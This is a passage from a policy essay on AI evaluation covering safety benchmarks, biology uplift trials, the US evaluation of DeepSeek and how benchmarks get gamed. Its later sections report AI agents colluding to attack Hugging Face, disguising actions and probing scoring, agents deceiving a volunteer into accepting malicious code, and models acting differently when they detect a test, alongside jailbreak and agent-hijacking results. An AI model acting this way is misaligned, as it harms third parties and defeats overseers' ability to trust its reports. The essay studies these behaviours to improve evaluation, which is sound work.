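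The costs are modest. The team's rule of thumb is that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days. Models that do badly on the cheap question sets would not be tested on the agent tasks, and a company would run only a sample of those tasks, such as 50 of the 500 problems in one coding benchmark. The team also wants the benchmarks and threshold updated every six months.

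None of the four benchmarks concerns a harmful act, so a model that is exceptional only at cyberattacks would still pass unnoticed.

### Propensity and the dual trigger

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) tries to close this gap with a "dual trigger". The authority would classify a model partly on its general capability and partly on the harmful propensities that safety benchmarks reveal. He calls the benchmarks a "propensity filter" because they test for harmful behaviour directly rather than inferring it from a model's intelligence. He notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark of hazardous requests.

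Testing would have two tiers. In the first, every general-purpose model would take inexpensive capability tests and some quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in simulated chats. Models above a capability threshold, and those meant for sensitive fields like medical diagnostics, would then take targeted tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Other models would skip the second tier unless the quick checks found signs of risk.

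The tiers partly defeat the purpose of the trigger. Vanschoren wants to catch models that are unremarkable in general but dangerous in a particular way. Yet the first tier has no test for cyber or biological risks, so a model that falls below the capability threshold and isn't meant for a sensitive field would never get the tests that could reveal its danger. Adding a short cyber and biology test to the first tier would fix this with little extra testing.

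The two triggers also overlap more than you would expect from their names. His examples of tests for loss of control include METR's time horizon, which measures a capability, namely how long a task a model can complete. For manipulation he lists TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a model can do well on those just by knowing more.

Propensity scores overstate the risk of some models and understate the risk of others. A weak model that attempts every harmful request and fails scores as dangerous, although it adds nothing to an attacker's chances of success. A capable model that refuses every harmful request scores as safe, but if its weights are public, anyone with some skill can train it to stop refusing. For such a model, h in the formula depends on the attacker, not on the propensity score.

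### How closely safety scores track capability

The best-known evidence on this overlap comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks, using the same principal-components method as the later EU proposal. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to look less safe.

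| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Answering without stereotypes | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
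| BBQ, questions with too little information | Answering without stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure ETHICS and TruthfulQA measured general capability as well as the tests designed for it. A developer could raise its scores on both just by training a larger model, and could then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

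The split in the table mostly matches the distinction between knowledge and propensity. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a wrong, while MACHIAVELLI records whether it commits one when that would help it win. The team cautions against relying on this distinction without measuring, and the BBQ results support that caution, since the benchmark's two halves cover the same subject but gave opposite results.

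A test can still be useful for safety when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that knows more medicine will recommend fewer dangerous doses, which benefits patients even if the improvement is classed as a capability. But the correlation does undermine a developer's claim to have done something for safety beyond making the model better in general. A metric's usefulness also depends on what people compare with it. The Brier score, which penalises confident wrong answers, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when the team compared different language models, but it can still show which of two methods makes a single model's confidence more realistic.

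The low correlations are less certain than the high ones. With 26 models, the 95% interval around Discrim-Eval's 33.2% correlation runs from about −6% to 64%. The real uncertainty is larger because several of the models came from the same families. The team counted correlations under 40% as low, and Discrim-Eval's might not be below that with a different set of models.

Later work has mostly supported the main finding. In 2026, Desai and colleagues studied 53 models and also found that scores on several groups of safety benchmarks rise with capability. On BBQ, however, they found that accuracy correlated positively with reasoning ability, while Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation for the questions with too little information. The teams used models two years apart and may have scored the questions differently. GPQA's makers hoped it would support research on supervising AI systems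 that know more than their supervisors, but the 2025 proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues uses it simply as a capability test. The exact percentages are out of date because companies have since replaced the models, but a regulator can repeat the calculation on current models at little expense.

### Number of users

Harms that depend on the number of users are different in kind. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, focus mainly on bias. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one side of a political question has a trivial effect on one person, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. This could happen without an advanced model or any misuse. The researchers think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but they don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

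They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Each month, every company that offers the model would report how many people sent it more than some small number of requests, and the authority would add up the reports. Only companies with thousands of users would have to report, and a model's reach would count towards its classification only if it was in the millions. That threshold is far above the 10,000 registered business users at which the Act already presumes significant reach, although a single business can serve many people.

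Röttger and colleagues rejected easier measures. Downloads and social media mentions show popularity rather than use, and surveys fail because most people don't know which version of a model answered them. Even company records are incomplete, since a business that builds a product on someone else's model counts as one user of that model. The researchers would have the business report its own users, though this would count some people more than once.

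The user count deliberately leaves out people who run a downloaded model on their own computers for their own use. That makes sense for political bias, because there are too few of them to move public opinion. But it also leaves out some of the people who matter most for biological weapons, where one competent user with bad intentions is more dangerous than ten million harmless users. The number of users is therefore a reasonable proxy for the risk of harms like political bias, but nearly useless for harms like biological weapons.

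### Biology as a test case

Biology offers the clearest comparison between a proxy that is easy to measure and one that is hard to measure. Leading models have outperformed human experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experimental planning and troubleshooting. If lack of knowledge were the main obstacle to making a dangerous virus, we could infer from these scores that chatbots had removed much of that obstacle.

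In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, chosen for their scores on relevant biology benchmarks. The safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, were off.

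Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed all three core steps of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The people who judged success didn't know which group a participant was in.

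Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference is well within what chance would produce. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without did, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

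Because too few people finished for the main comparison to show much, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely reading is a modest benefit, but the interval also includes a modest handicap and more than a doubling of the chance of success. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

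The participants' chat records help explain why benchmark and laboratory results differed. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. Participants who had access to models ordered materials sooner than those who didn't, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. A benchmark supplies a well-formed question and grades the answer, whereas these participants had to work out what to ask, notice mistakes and do the work by hand.

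For these novices and these models, then, a regulator who relied on knowledge benchmarks would have overestimated the danger. It would be just as wrong to conclude that the models were safe. The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without models, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

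A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% (z₁ = 1.645, z₂ = 0.842). The trial had fewer than a third as many per group, and it already required up to 24,000 hours of participants' time in a secure laboratory.

The result also applies only to novices who work alone for eight weeks. A trained biologist could spot the wrong sequences and might gain more from the same model, or she might gain less because she already knows the method. A group could divide the work. Someone with a year could turn faster progress through the early steps into a finished product.

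The trial also does not cover later models. It ended in August 2025, and companies had released stronger models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. No trial of this kind appears to have been published with models from 2026. Errors in DNA sequences were a main reason the help fell short, so a model that makes fewer of them could produce a different result with the same volunteers. Uplift trials are slow, which is a serious weakness for regulation because many users have already switched to newer models when the results are published.

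### A precedent from medicine

Medical researchers have long used such proxies, which they call surrogate endpoints. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and assume that a treatment that improves it will also help the patient.

That assumption failed in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have had a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and they assumed this would save lives. The researchers took patients whose irregular beats the drugs had reduced, and gave some of them the drugs and others a placebo. More patients died on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than on the placebo, probably because the drugs could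 themselves cause fatal heart rhythms. The researchers stopped giving those two drugs in 1989.

The heartbeat measurements were sound and did correlate with death, but doctors lacked evidence that changing the proxy would change the outcome in the same direction. Most AI benchmarks lack this evidence too. If a regulator required developers to lower their models' scores on a test of virology knowledge, a developer might remove the facts that the questions ask about but leave intact the step-by-step help that seems to have been most useful to the novices growing cells. The score would fall, but the model might still give novices as much uplift as before.

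CAST could count deaths, but a biosecurity trial can only count completed laboratory tasks, which are themselves a surrogate for an attack. Even so, uplift is much closer to the harm than a knowledge score. A regulator can't run a trial for every model, but it could use occasional trials to check cheaper tests. It would give volunteers several models with different benchmark scores and see whether the higher-scoring ones help people more. If they do, the benchmark can stand in for uplift until models or users change enough to require another trial. If they don't, the benchmark may still be useful for deciding which models to examine, as compute is, but a low score wouldn't justify calling a model safe.

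## Should evaluators search for unknown hazards or test for listed ones?

A proxy can only stand for a harm that somebody has already named. Evaluators who start from a named harm usually practise policy-driven evaluation, in which a decision, a rule or a policy audience determines what they test and how they report it. Discovery-driven evaluation searches for hazards or behaviours that nobody has specified. For example, a tester might give an AI agent a long task and read everything it did for signs of trouble. Both approaches need the same experts, computing time and access to models, so an evaluator with three weeks before a release has to decide how to divide that time between the 200 cyber prompts and looking for something new.

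### Research science and regulatory science

Governments faced a similar choice over chemicals and drugs. *Back from the Brink* (Jasanoff, 2021) describes how US voters demanded protection from hazards such as radiation, toxic emissions and untested drugs. The laws that followed required companies to supply expensive information before they could do many kinds of business, and agencies relied on a growing "fifth branch" of scientific advisers to interpret it.

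Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, used that phrase as the title of a 1990 book. Making Science Public's *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science* (2014) credits the book with establishing the idea of "regulatory science". One of its tables contrasts regulatory science with research science, roughly as follows.

| | Research science | Regulatory science |
|---|---|---|
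| Goal | Original and significant findings | Findings that bear on a policy |
| Deadline | Open-ended | Set by law or political pressure |
| Usual product | Published papers | Studies and data analyses, often unpublished |
| Answerable to | Other scientists | Legislators, courts and the press |
| Standard of proof | Methods that peers accept, and statistical significance | Approved protocols, and legal tests such as "substantial evidence" |

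The deadline matters most in practice, because a regulator who waits for more data has in effect decided to leave things as they are. Jasanoff calls what the regulator needs "serviceable truth", and Making Science Public also quotes her plainer description, science that is "good enough for decisions". That science has to survive scientific criticism, but the people exposed to a risk shouldn't have to wait for certainty that may never come.

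The policy scholar Liora Salter used the term "mandated science" for much the same activity, and one scientist she interviewed said it was screening rather than science. Jasanoff is less dismissive. She holds that people who make knowledge for policy work under different criteria of validity, not necessarily lower ones. *Expertise and Regulatory Science* adds that regulatory science has to meet both scientific and normative demands, which helps explain why scientists and politicians both attack it.

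Discovery-driven evaluation resembles research science, and policy-driven evaluation resembles regulatory science. But discovery-driven evaluation is no more neutral. Jasanoff argues that an experimenter's choice of what to investigate is already a bias. This also applies to people who look for unknown hazards, because their tools, funding and previous worries influence where they look. A team of security experts, for example, is likely to find security problems.

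### Tests that policymakers will act on

Kevin Wei, a fellow at the US think tank RAND, argues for policy-driven evaluation in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*. He advises evaluators to ask whether demonstrating a capability would make policymakers pay attention and act. This may mean testing capabilities that are not the most worrying in isolation, as long as they connect with something policymakers already care about and with a policy measure they can use. His examples of such measures are export controls and the Biological Weapons Convention.

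He then recommends choosing a method by weighing realism against cost. Both increase through RAND's sequence of evaluations: multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, long multi-step tasks, and uplift trials.

Finally, Wei wants evaluators to attach each result to a threshold and to a risk model, an account of how the capability would lead to harm. Policymakers may have one minute for a one-page summary, and they can't tell from a score alone what it means for the world. A minister can't act on "The model scored 62%", but she can act on "The model can supply working attacks on the software that most hospitals use, so its unrestricted version should go only to vetted defenders." A threshold also makes gradual change harder to miss. If each of five releases adds four points to a model's cyber score, no single increase looks alarming, but the total is 20 points.

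The argument for choosing tests this way is stronger than it may sound. A rough way to value a test is

value = chance that someone acts on the result × harm that the action prevents

Testing for a less serious hazard can prevent more harm if people are more likely to act on the result. Suppose acting on one test's result would prevent 100 units of harm, but there is only a 1% chance that anyone will act. Acting on a second test's result would prevent 20 units, and the chance of action is 30%. The expected harm prevented is 1 unit for the first test and 6 for the second.

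But evaluators who choose tests for this reason can't use them to estimate a model's overall risk. If ten hazards had a combined risk of 40 units and evaluators measured 12 units in three drawn at random, they could multiply by 10/3 to estimate the total at 40. That estimate would be rough but unbiased. If they chose the three hazards that ministers already worry about, the same calculation wouldn't give a valid estimate. Three dramatic hazards with a combined risk of 24 units would give an estimate of 80, and three familiar but minor ones with a combined risk of 6 would give 20. Evaluators couldn't tell whether their estimate was too high or too low without measuring the other seven. Even random sampling requires a complete list of hazards, which nobody has.

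Wei doesn't claim that such a suite measures total risk, and RAND tries to cover many benchmarks and models so that policymakers can see the whole landscape. The danger is that someone will later read good results on the selected tests as showing that a model is safe. As a safeguard, Duan, who calls benchmarks essential but insufficient for governments to enforce safety standards, suggests that benchmark makers almost never put "safety" in a benchmark's name and that they say which narrower property it tests.

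Research can also change which hazards policymakers pay attention to. Ministers worry about biological weapons partly because researchers showed them reasons to. If every evaluator tested only for hazards that policymakers already worry about, nobody would produce the evidence that draws attention to the next one.

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that chasing attention creates a further problem, because the media reward frightening demonstrations of capability. A headline that a model "can" deceive people works almost as well if the model does so 1% of the time as if it does so 50% of the time, so evaluators get little credit for measuring the rate. Developers can also benefit, because a frightening result implies a powerful product. Readers who were already worried see a dangerous model, while sceptics answer that the testers told it to misbehave.

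Leicht also warns that if evaluators raise concerns about a model, the company releases it anyway and nothing goes wrong, opponents of regulation will cite the case to dismiss later warnings. He proposes that someone, not necessarily the evaluator, should turn each set of results into a recommendation, ranging from no release to unrestricted release. This agrees with Wei's advice to attach a policy lever, and it also lets people check afterwards whether the concerns were justified.

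### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

An evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how a policy goal shapes a test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, conducted the evaluation. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models. CAISI is also responsible for assessing the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and possible security vulnerabilities and foreign influence.

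CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

| Variable | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best US model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks |
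| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common attack, against 8% for US models |
| Political narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
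| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

The variables closely follow the tasks CAISI was given. They include cost and downloads, which a model safety researcher would probably not have chosen but which a government worried about dependence on foreign technology needs.

The jailbreaking result is the most convincing. Even if CAISI had used only 50 requests, the Wilson interval for DeepSeek would start at about 84% and the interval for the US models would end at about 19%. However, the figures come from one well-known attack. American companies may have trained their models to resist it, so a new attack might produce a smaller gap.

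The ratios are harder to interpret because they leave out the underlying rates. An agent that is 12 times more likely to obey a hijacker could do so 12% of the time instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 5%, and a company deciding whether to use it would want to know which. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports the rates for the political narratives, which were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, against 2% to 3% for US models. The language of the question can matter as much as the model. In a later test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

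The most forceful critic was Eric Hartford, who has a stake in the argument because he makes models without the usual refusals. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the evaluation a political "hit piece". He points out that it contains no evidence of spyware or back doors, although some people online thought it did. He also says it conflates using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, with running the downloaded model on a private computer, which does not.

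His complaints about the design vary in strength. He says CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but it included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also free to download. He is right that outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks, but publishing the questions would let companies train on them. He attributes the jailbreaking result to DeepSeek's smaller budget for safety training, which may be the cause, but the cause makes no difference to users. His best point is that CAISI tested every model for Chinese political bias but didn't test any for American political bias. The test can show that DeepSeek repeats Chinese government claims more often, but it can't show that American models are less politically biased overall.

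The cost finding was also fragile, because model prices change. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes technology news, reported that the comparison used the prices companies charge for access to their models, and that DeepSeek had just released newer models at less than half the old price. If the newer models did the same work using the same amount of text, they would have cost at least 23% less than the American model instead of more.

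Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, gave the main defence of the evaluation, saying it was "clear that American AI dominates". Most readers will have seen only this claim. CAISI's evaluators, who work for him, claimed much less, limiting their conclusion to fit the evidence. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's disclaimers, which say that the results are preliminary, that the measurements have known limitations, and that CAISI does not assert any model's superiority in general.

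CAISI's later work is evidence against the charge that it skews its measurements to favour American companies. In a 2026 assessment, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably more resistant to hijacking than other models with downloadable weights. When it tested DeepSeek V4, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced one of the company's own results to check its setup. It still put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones. Policy mainly affected which variables and models CAISI chose for the DeepSeek evaluation and, as far as anyone can tell, had much less effect on the measurements.

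### What the 2026 incidents revealed

The argument for searching for unknown hazards is that tests for listed hazards can miss them. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues surveyed, 170 cover known hazards. Two incidents in July 2026 provided much better evidence for this argument than there was before.

In the first, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

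An ExploitGym score would have shown none of this. Wijk and colleagues learned that agents could organise large joint projects, and that some would risk failing their own task to gather information for the others. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents also disguised some of their actions. Disguised actions are a serious problem for all evaluators, because transcripts are their main evidence of what an agent did.

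Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the benchmark. An impossible task in an ordinary capability test only lowers the score, but here it gave agents a reason to attack the scoring system.

The second incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI, its staff ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet, for a total of 19 such actions. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the runs covered seven models, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project.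 A human reviewer rejected the code.

AISI had not previously seen an agent target real people in this way. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* notes that the institute's red team had spent more than two years evaluating safeguards against people who misuse a model. In July, however, nobody was misusing the model. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express in *Why AI companies must keep testing powerful AI models* that the government had set up AISI to identify new behaviour like this.

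The 8% of runs with unsanctioned action is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The figure combines runs from seven models, and the runs weren't independent, because agents in some runs used account details left by agents in earlier ones. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against cyber misuse. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI's acknowledgement that these design choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree.

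The behaviour was far rarer under other conditions. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three cases, or about one in 47,000 runs, in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. At that rate, a test of 200 runs would have a 0.4% chance of including a case, and an evaluator would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A small fixed benchmark is therefore a poor way to find rare behaviour unless the evaluator already knows which conditions produce it.

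The incidents support discovery-driven evaluation less directly than they seem to. Both teams were testing for a listed hazard, offensive cyber capability, rather than searching for unknown ones, and AISI noticed the problem because its security staff saw unusual data transfers. Coordination between AI systems was also a known hazard, since the EU's Code already lists collusion with other AI systems as a propensity to consider. Still, one of the Hugging Face investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a surprise and a major warning. Experts did not expect this listed hazard to appear on such a scale so soon.

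Evaluators can still run listed tests, but they should keep full records and pay people to examine them for behaviour that the score doesn't count. This is expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, and they still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

### False alarms

People who look for anything unusual will find something, even where nothing is wrong. Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with its predecessor on 20 unrelated behaviours, such as flattery, secrecy and overconfidence, and the two models are in fact identical in all of them. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is

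1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

An evaluator who reports only the alarming comparison, and doesn't mention the other 19, will publish a false finding about two times in three.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each comparison. Lowering the false-alarm rate for each comparison from 5% to 0.25% reduces the chance of any false alarm among 20 to about 5%. But evaluators then miss more real hazards. A comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level has only about a 41% chance at the 0.25% level.

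Scientists usually do better by separating exploratory testing, which looks for possible effects, from confirmatory testing, which checks one effect on new data with a method fixed in advance. Suppose that two of the 20 behaviours have changed. At the usual 5% level, the first round raises an average of 1.6 true alarms and 0.9 false ones, so more than a third of the alarms are false. If the evaluator repeats only the comparisons that raised an alarm, which adds only two or three comparisons, an average of 1.28 true alarms and 0.045 false ones remain. The false share falls to about 3%, and the evaluator still finds 64% of the real changes instead of 41%.

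This weakness doesn't apply to everything that exploration finds. Hugging Face's records show that agents attacked its servers, and no statistical correction will change that. One well-documented case proves that a behaviour can happen. Chance becomes a problem when people say how common the behaviour is, which model is worst or what caused it. For example, 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI found came from Mythos 5, which is a reason to test that model again. But the count doesn't measure how much more dangerous Mythos 5 is than Sol, because one run can contain several actions and the runs influenced one another.

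Definitions chosen after the fact add further uncertainty. Wijk and colleagues estimated that at least 20% of the agents in their data had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, with looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scoring, were around 50%. Both estimates can be valid, but a regulator can't write a rule about "the rate of interest in tampering" until someone defines the term.

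### The dispute over bisphenol A

Chemical regulators have argued for decades about what to do when exploratory studies and standard tests disagree. The best-known case is bisphenol A (BPA), which is used in hard plastics and food-can linings and weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen.

Companies test chemicals according to official guidelines, which specify details such as the number of animals, the doses and the organs to examine. University scientists studying BPA often used fewer animals but newer methods, and they measured a wider range of outcomes, including effects on the brain and behaviour. In a 2005 review, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted 115 animal studies of low doses. Of the 104 with government funding, 94 reported significant effects, while none of the 11 with industry funding did. Critics of industry saw bias in these numbers. Defenders of the standard tests replied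 that small academic studies of many outcomes produce false alarms.

In 2012, US government agencies began the CLARITY-BPA programme to settle the matter. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a large guideline study on rats, with five doses from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. Fourteen university teams received animals or tissue from the same experiment and looked for effects of their own choosing. They didn't know which samples came from treated animals until they had submitted their data. Everyone used the same breed of rat, the same doses and the same laboratory, which removed several of the usual explanations for disagreement.

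They disagreed anyway. The FDA scientists concluded in 2018 that BPA had minimal effects, and the agency said BPA's authorised uses remained safe. In a 2019 review of the university results, Gail Prins and colleagues reported consistent effects on several organs, some at the lowest dose.

Much of the argument was about effects that didn't increase with the dose. In the FDA's own study, some of the female rats on the lowest dose had more mammary tumours than untreated rats, but those on higher doses did not. A toxicologist who expects higher doses to do more harm would suspect a false alarm, of the kind that arises when a study makes many comparisons. A hormone specialist would find the result plausible, because hormones can act differently at low and high doses. Sharing animals couldn't settle this, because the two groups had not agreed beforehand on what such a pattern would mean.

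European and American regulators later took different positions on BPA. In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake for BPA by a factor of 20,000, largely because of an effect on immune cells in mice that standard guideline studies don't normally measure. Germany's risk assessment institute disputed the new limit. The EU then banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

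AI evaluators could copy the best part of CLARITY-BPA by giving a standard testing team and several academic teams the same model, computing budget and transcripts. They would also need to agree on how to interpret the results before seeing them, which the BPA researchers did not do. For example, they would need to decide whether misbehaviour that agents show with one harness but not another counts as a hazard or as a quirk of the setup. Researchers who decide this only after seeing the results will tend to choose the answer they already favoured.

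### From finding to standard test

The two kinds of evaluation fit together if exploratory findings are replicated and then become standard tests. This has happened at least once. Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, an open test of whether hidden instructions in emails and other data can hijack an AI agent. CAISI used it for experiments on an Anthropic model and had experts look for new attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Exploration improved the standard test, because a model that resisted the old attacks would otherwise have looked secure. The DeepSeek evaluation then included hijacking, which CAISI now treats as a key area of its work.

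AISI moved faster after its unexpected incident in July. By the end of September, AISI (2026) had published an evaluation that measures unsanctioned attacks in simulation, where they can't hurt anyone. Evaluators can use the attack rate to compare models, and AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. TNW reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. AISI could turn the incident into an evaluation because it had made the discovery itself, had the transcripts, and could get access to later models before their release.

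Most findings stall earlier, usually because evaluators can't replicate them. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI has since taken offline. Wijk and colleagues could read what it had done but couldn't run it, so they couldn't test whether it would do the same on a different task. Their agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full inquiry into such questions could take weeks or months.

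Evaluators who skip that stage can end up testing for the wrong thing. OpenAI first said, according to The Indian Express's summary, that agents had retrieved benchmark answers from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. A benchmark based on the first account would test whether models steal answers, and a model that tampers with its grader instead could pass.

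Few people have a reason to do the work needed to turn a newly discovered hazard into a standard test. Universities reward original findings, so repeating someone else's earns little credit. Journalists have little reason to return to a story they have already covered. A company gains nothing from helping outsiders reproduce its worst incident, and a regulator may not want to pay for a test until the hazard is on its official list. CAISI has used the cheating it found in agents' transcripts to write advice for other evaluators, but it describes the practices as preliminary suggestions, so nobody has to follow them.

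The last step is to turn a replicated finding into a standard test, which requires evaluators to stop changing the test. CAISI added questions to its political censorship test between its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. This probably improved the test, but CAISI warns that readers can't directly compare the two reports' scores. A simulation can also leave out the conditions that produced the behaviour, such as a real stranger who might answer a message.

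Authorities could cheaply remove the worst obstacle by requiring a company to preserve any model involved in a serious incident and let approved researchers run it in a secure setting until at least one independent team has tried to reproduce what happened.

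## What happens to a benchmark once compliance depends on it?

Once a law relies on a standard test, companies have a reason to improve the score whether or not the model becomes safer. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of problem in 1975, when he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where past relationships between interest rates and the money supply failed once the government relied on them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

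The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in 1976. Campbell's law holds that the more a number counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' test scores, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

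Goodhart's law predicts that a low failure rate on the 200 cyber prompts will stop indicating a safe model. Campbell's law also predicts that the company's safety staff will work on those prompts instead of on hazards the prompts leave out.

### How a score improves when safety doesn't

The simplest way to raise a benchmark score is to train the model on the test. A model that has seen the questions and answers can repeat the answers, as the pupils in Texarkana did. Developers often do this by accident, because they collect training text from the public web, where many benchmark makers publish their questions.

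A company can also raise its score without improving what the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose a program grades answers to the cyber prompts by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that". A developer could train the model to begin with that phrase and then supply the attack code. Scores can also rise without any dishonesty, because better reasoning alone raises them on safety benchmarks that track general capability.

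A company can also choose favourable test conditions, including which version of the model to submit. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. That version came second, but the one people could download ranked far lower. Even choosing among equally valid sets of prompts helps. If a model's true failure rate is 6% and the limit is 5%, the model has a 34% chance of passing on one random set of 200 prompts. The chance rises to about 88% if the company tries five sets and reports the best result.

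Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they classified a situation as a test.

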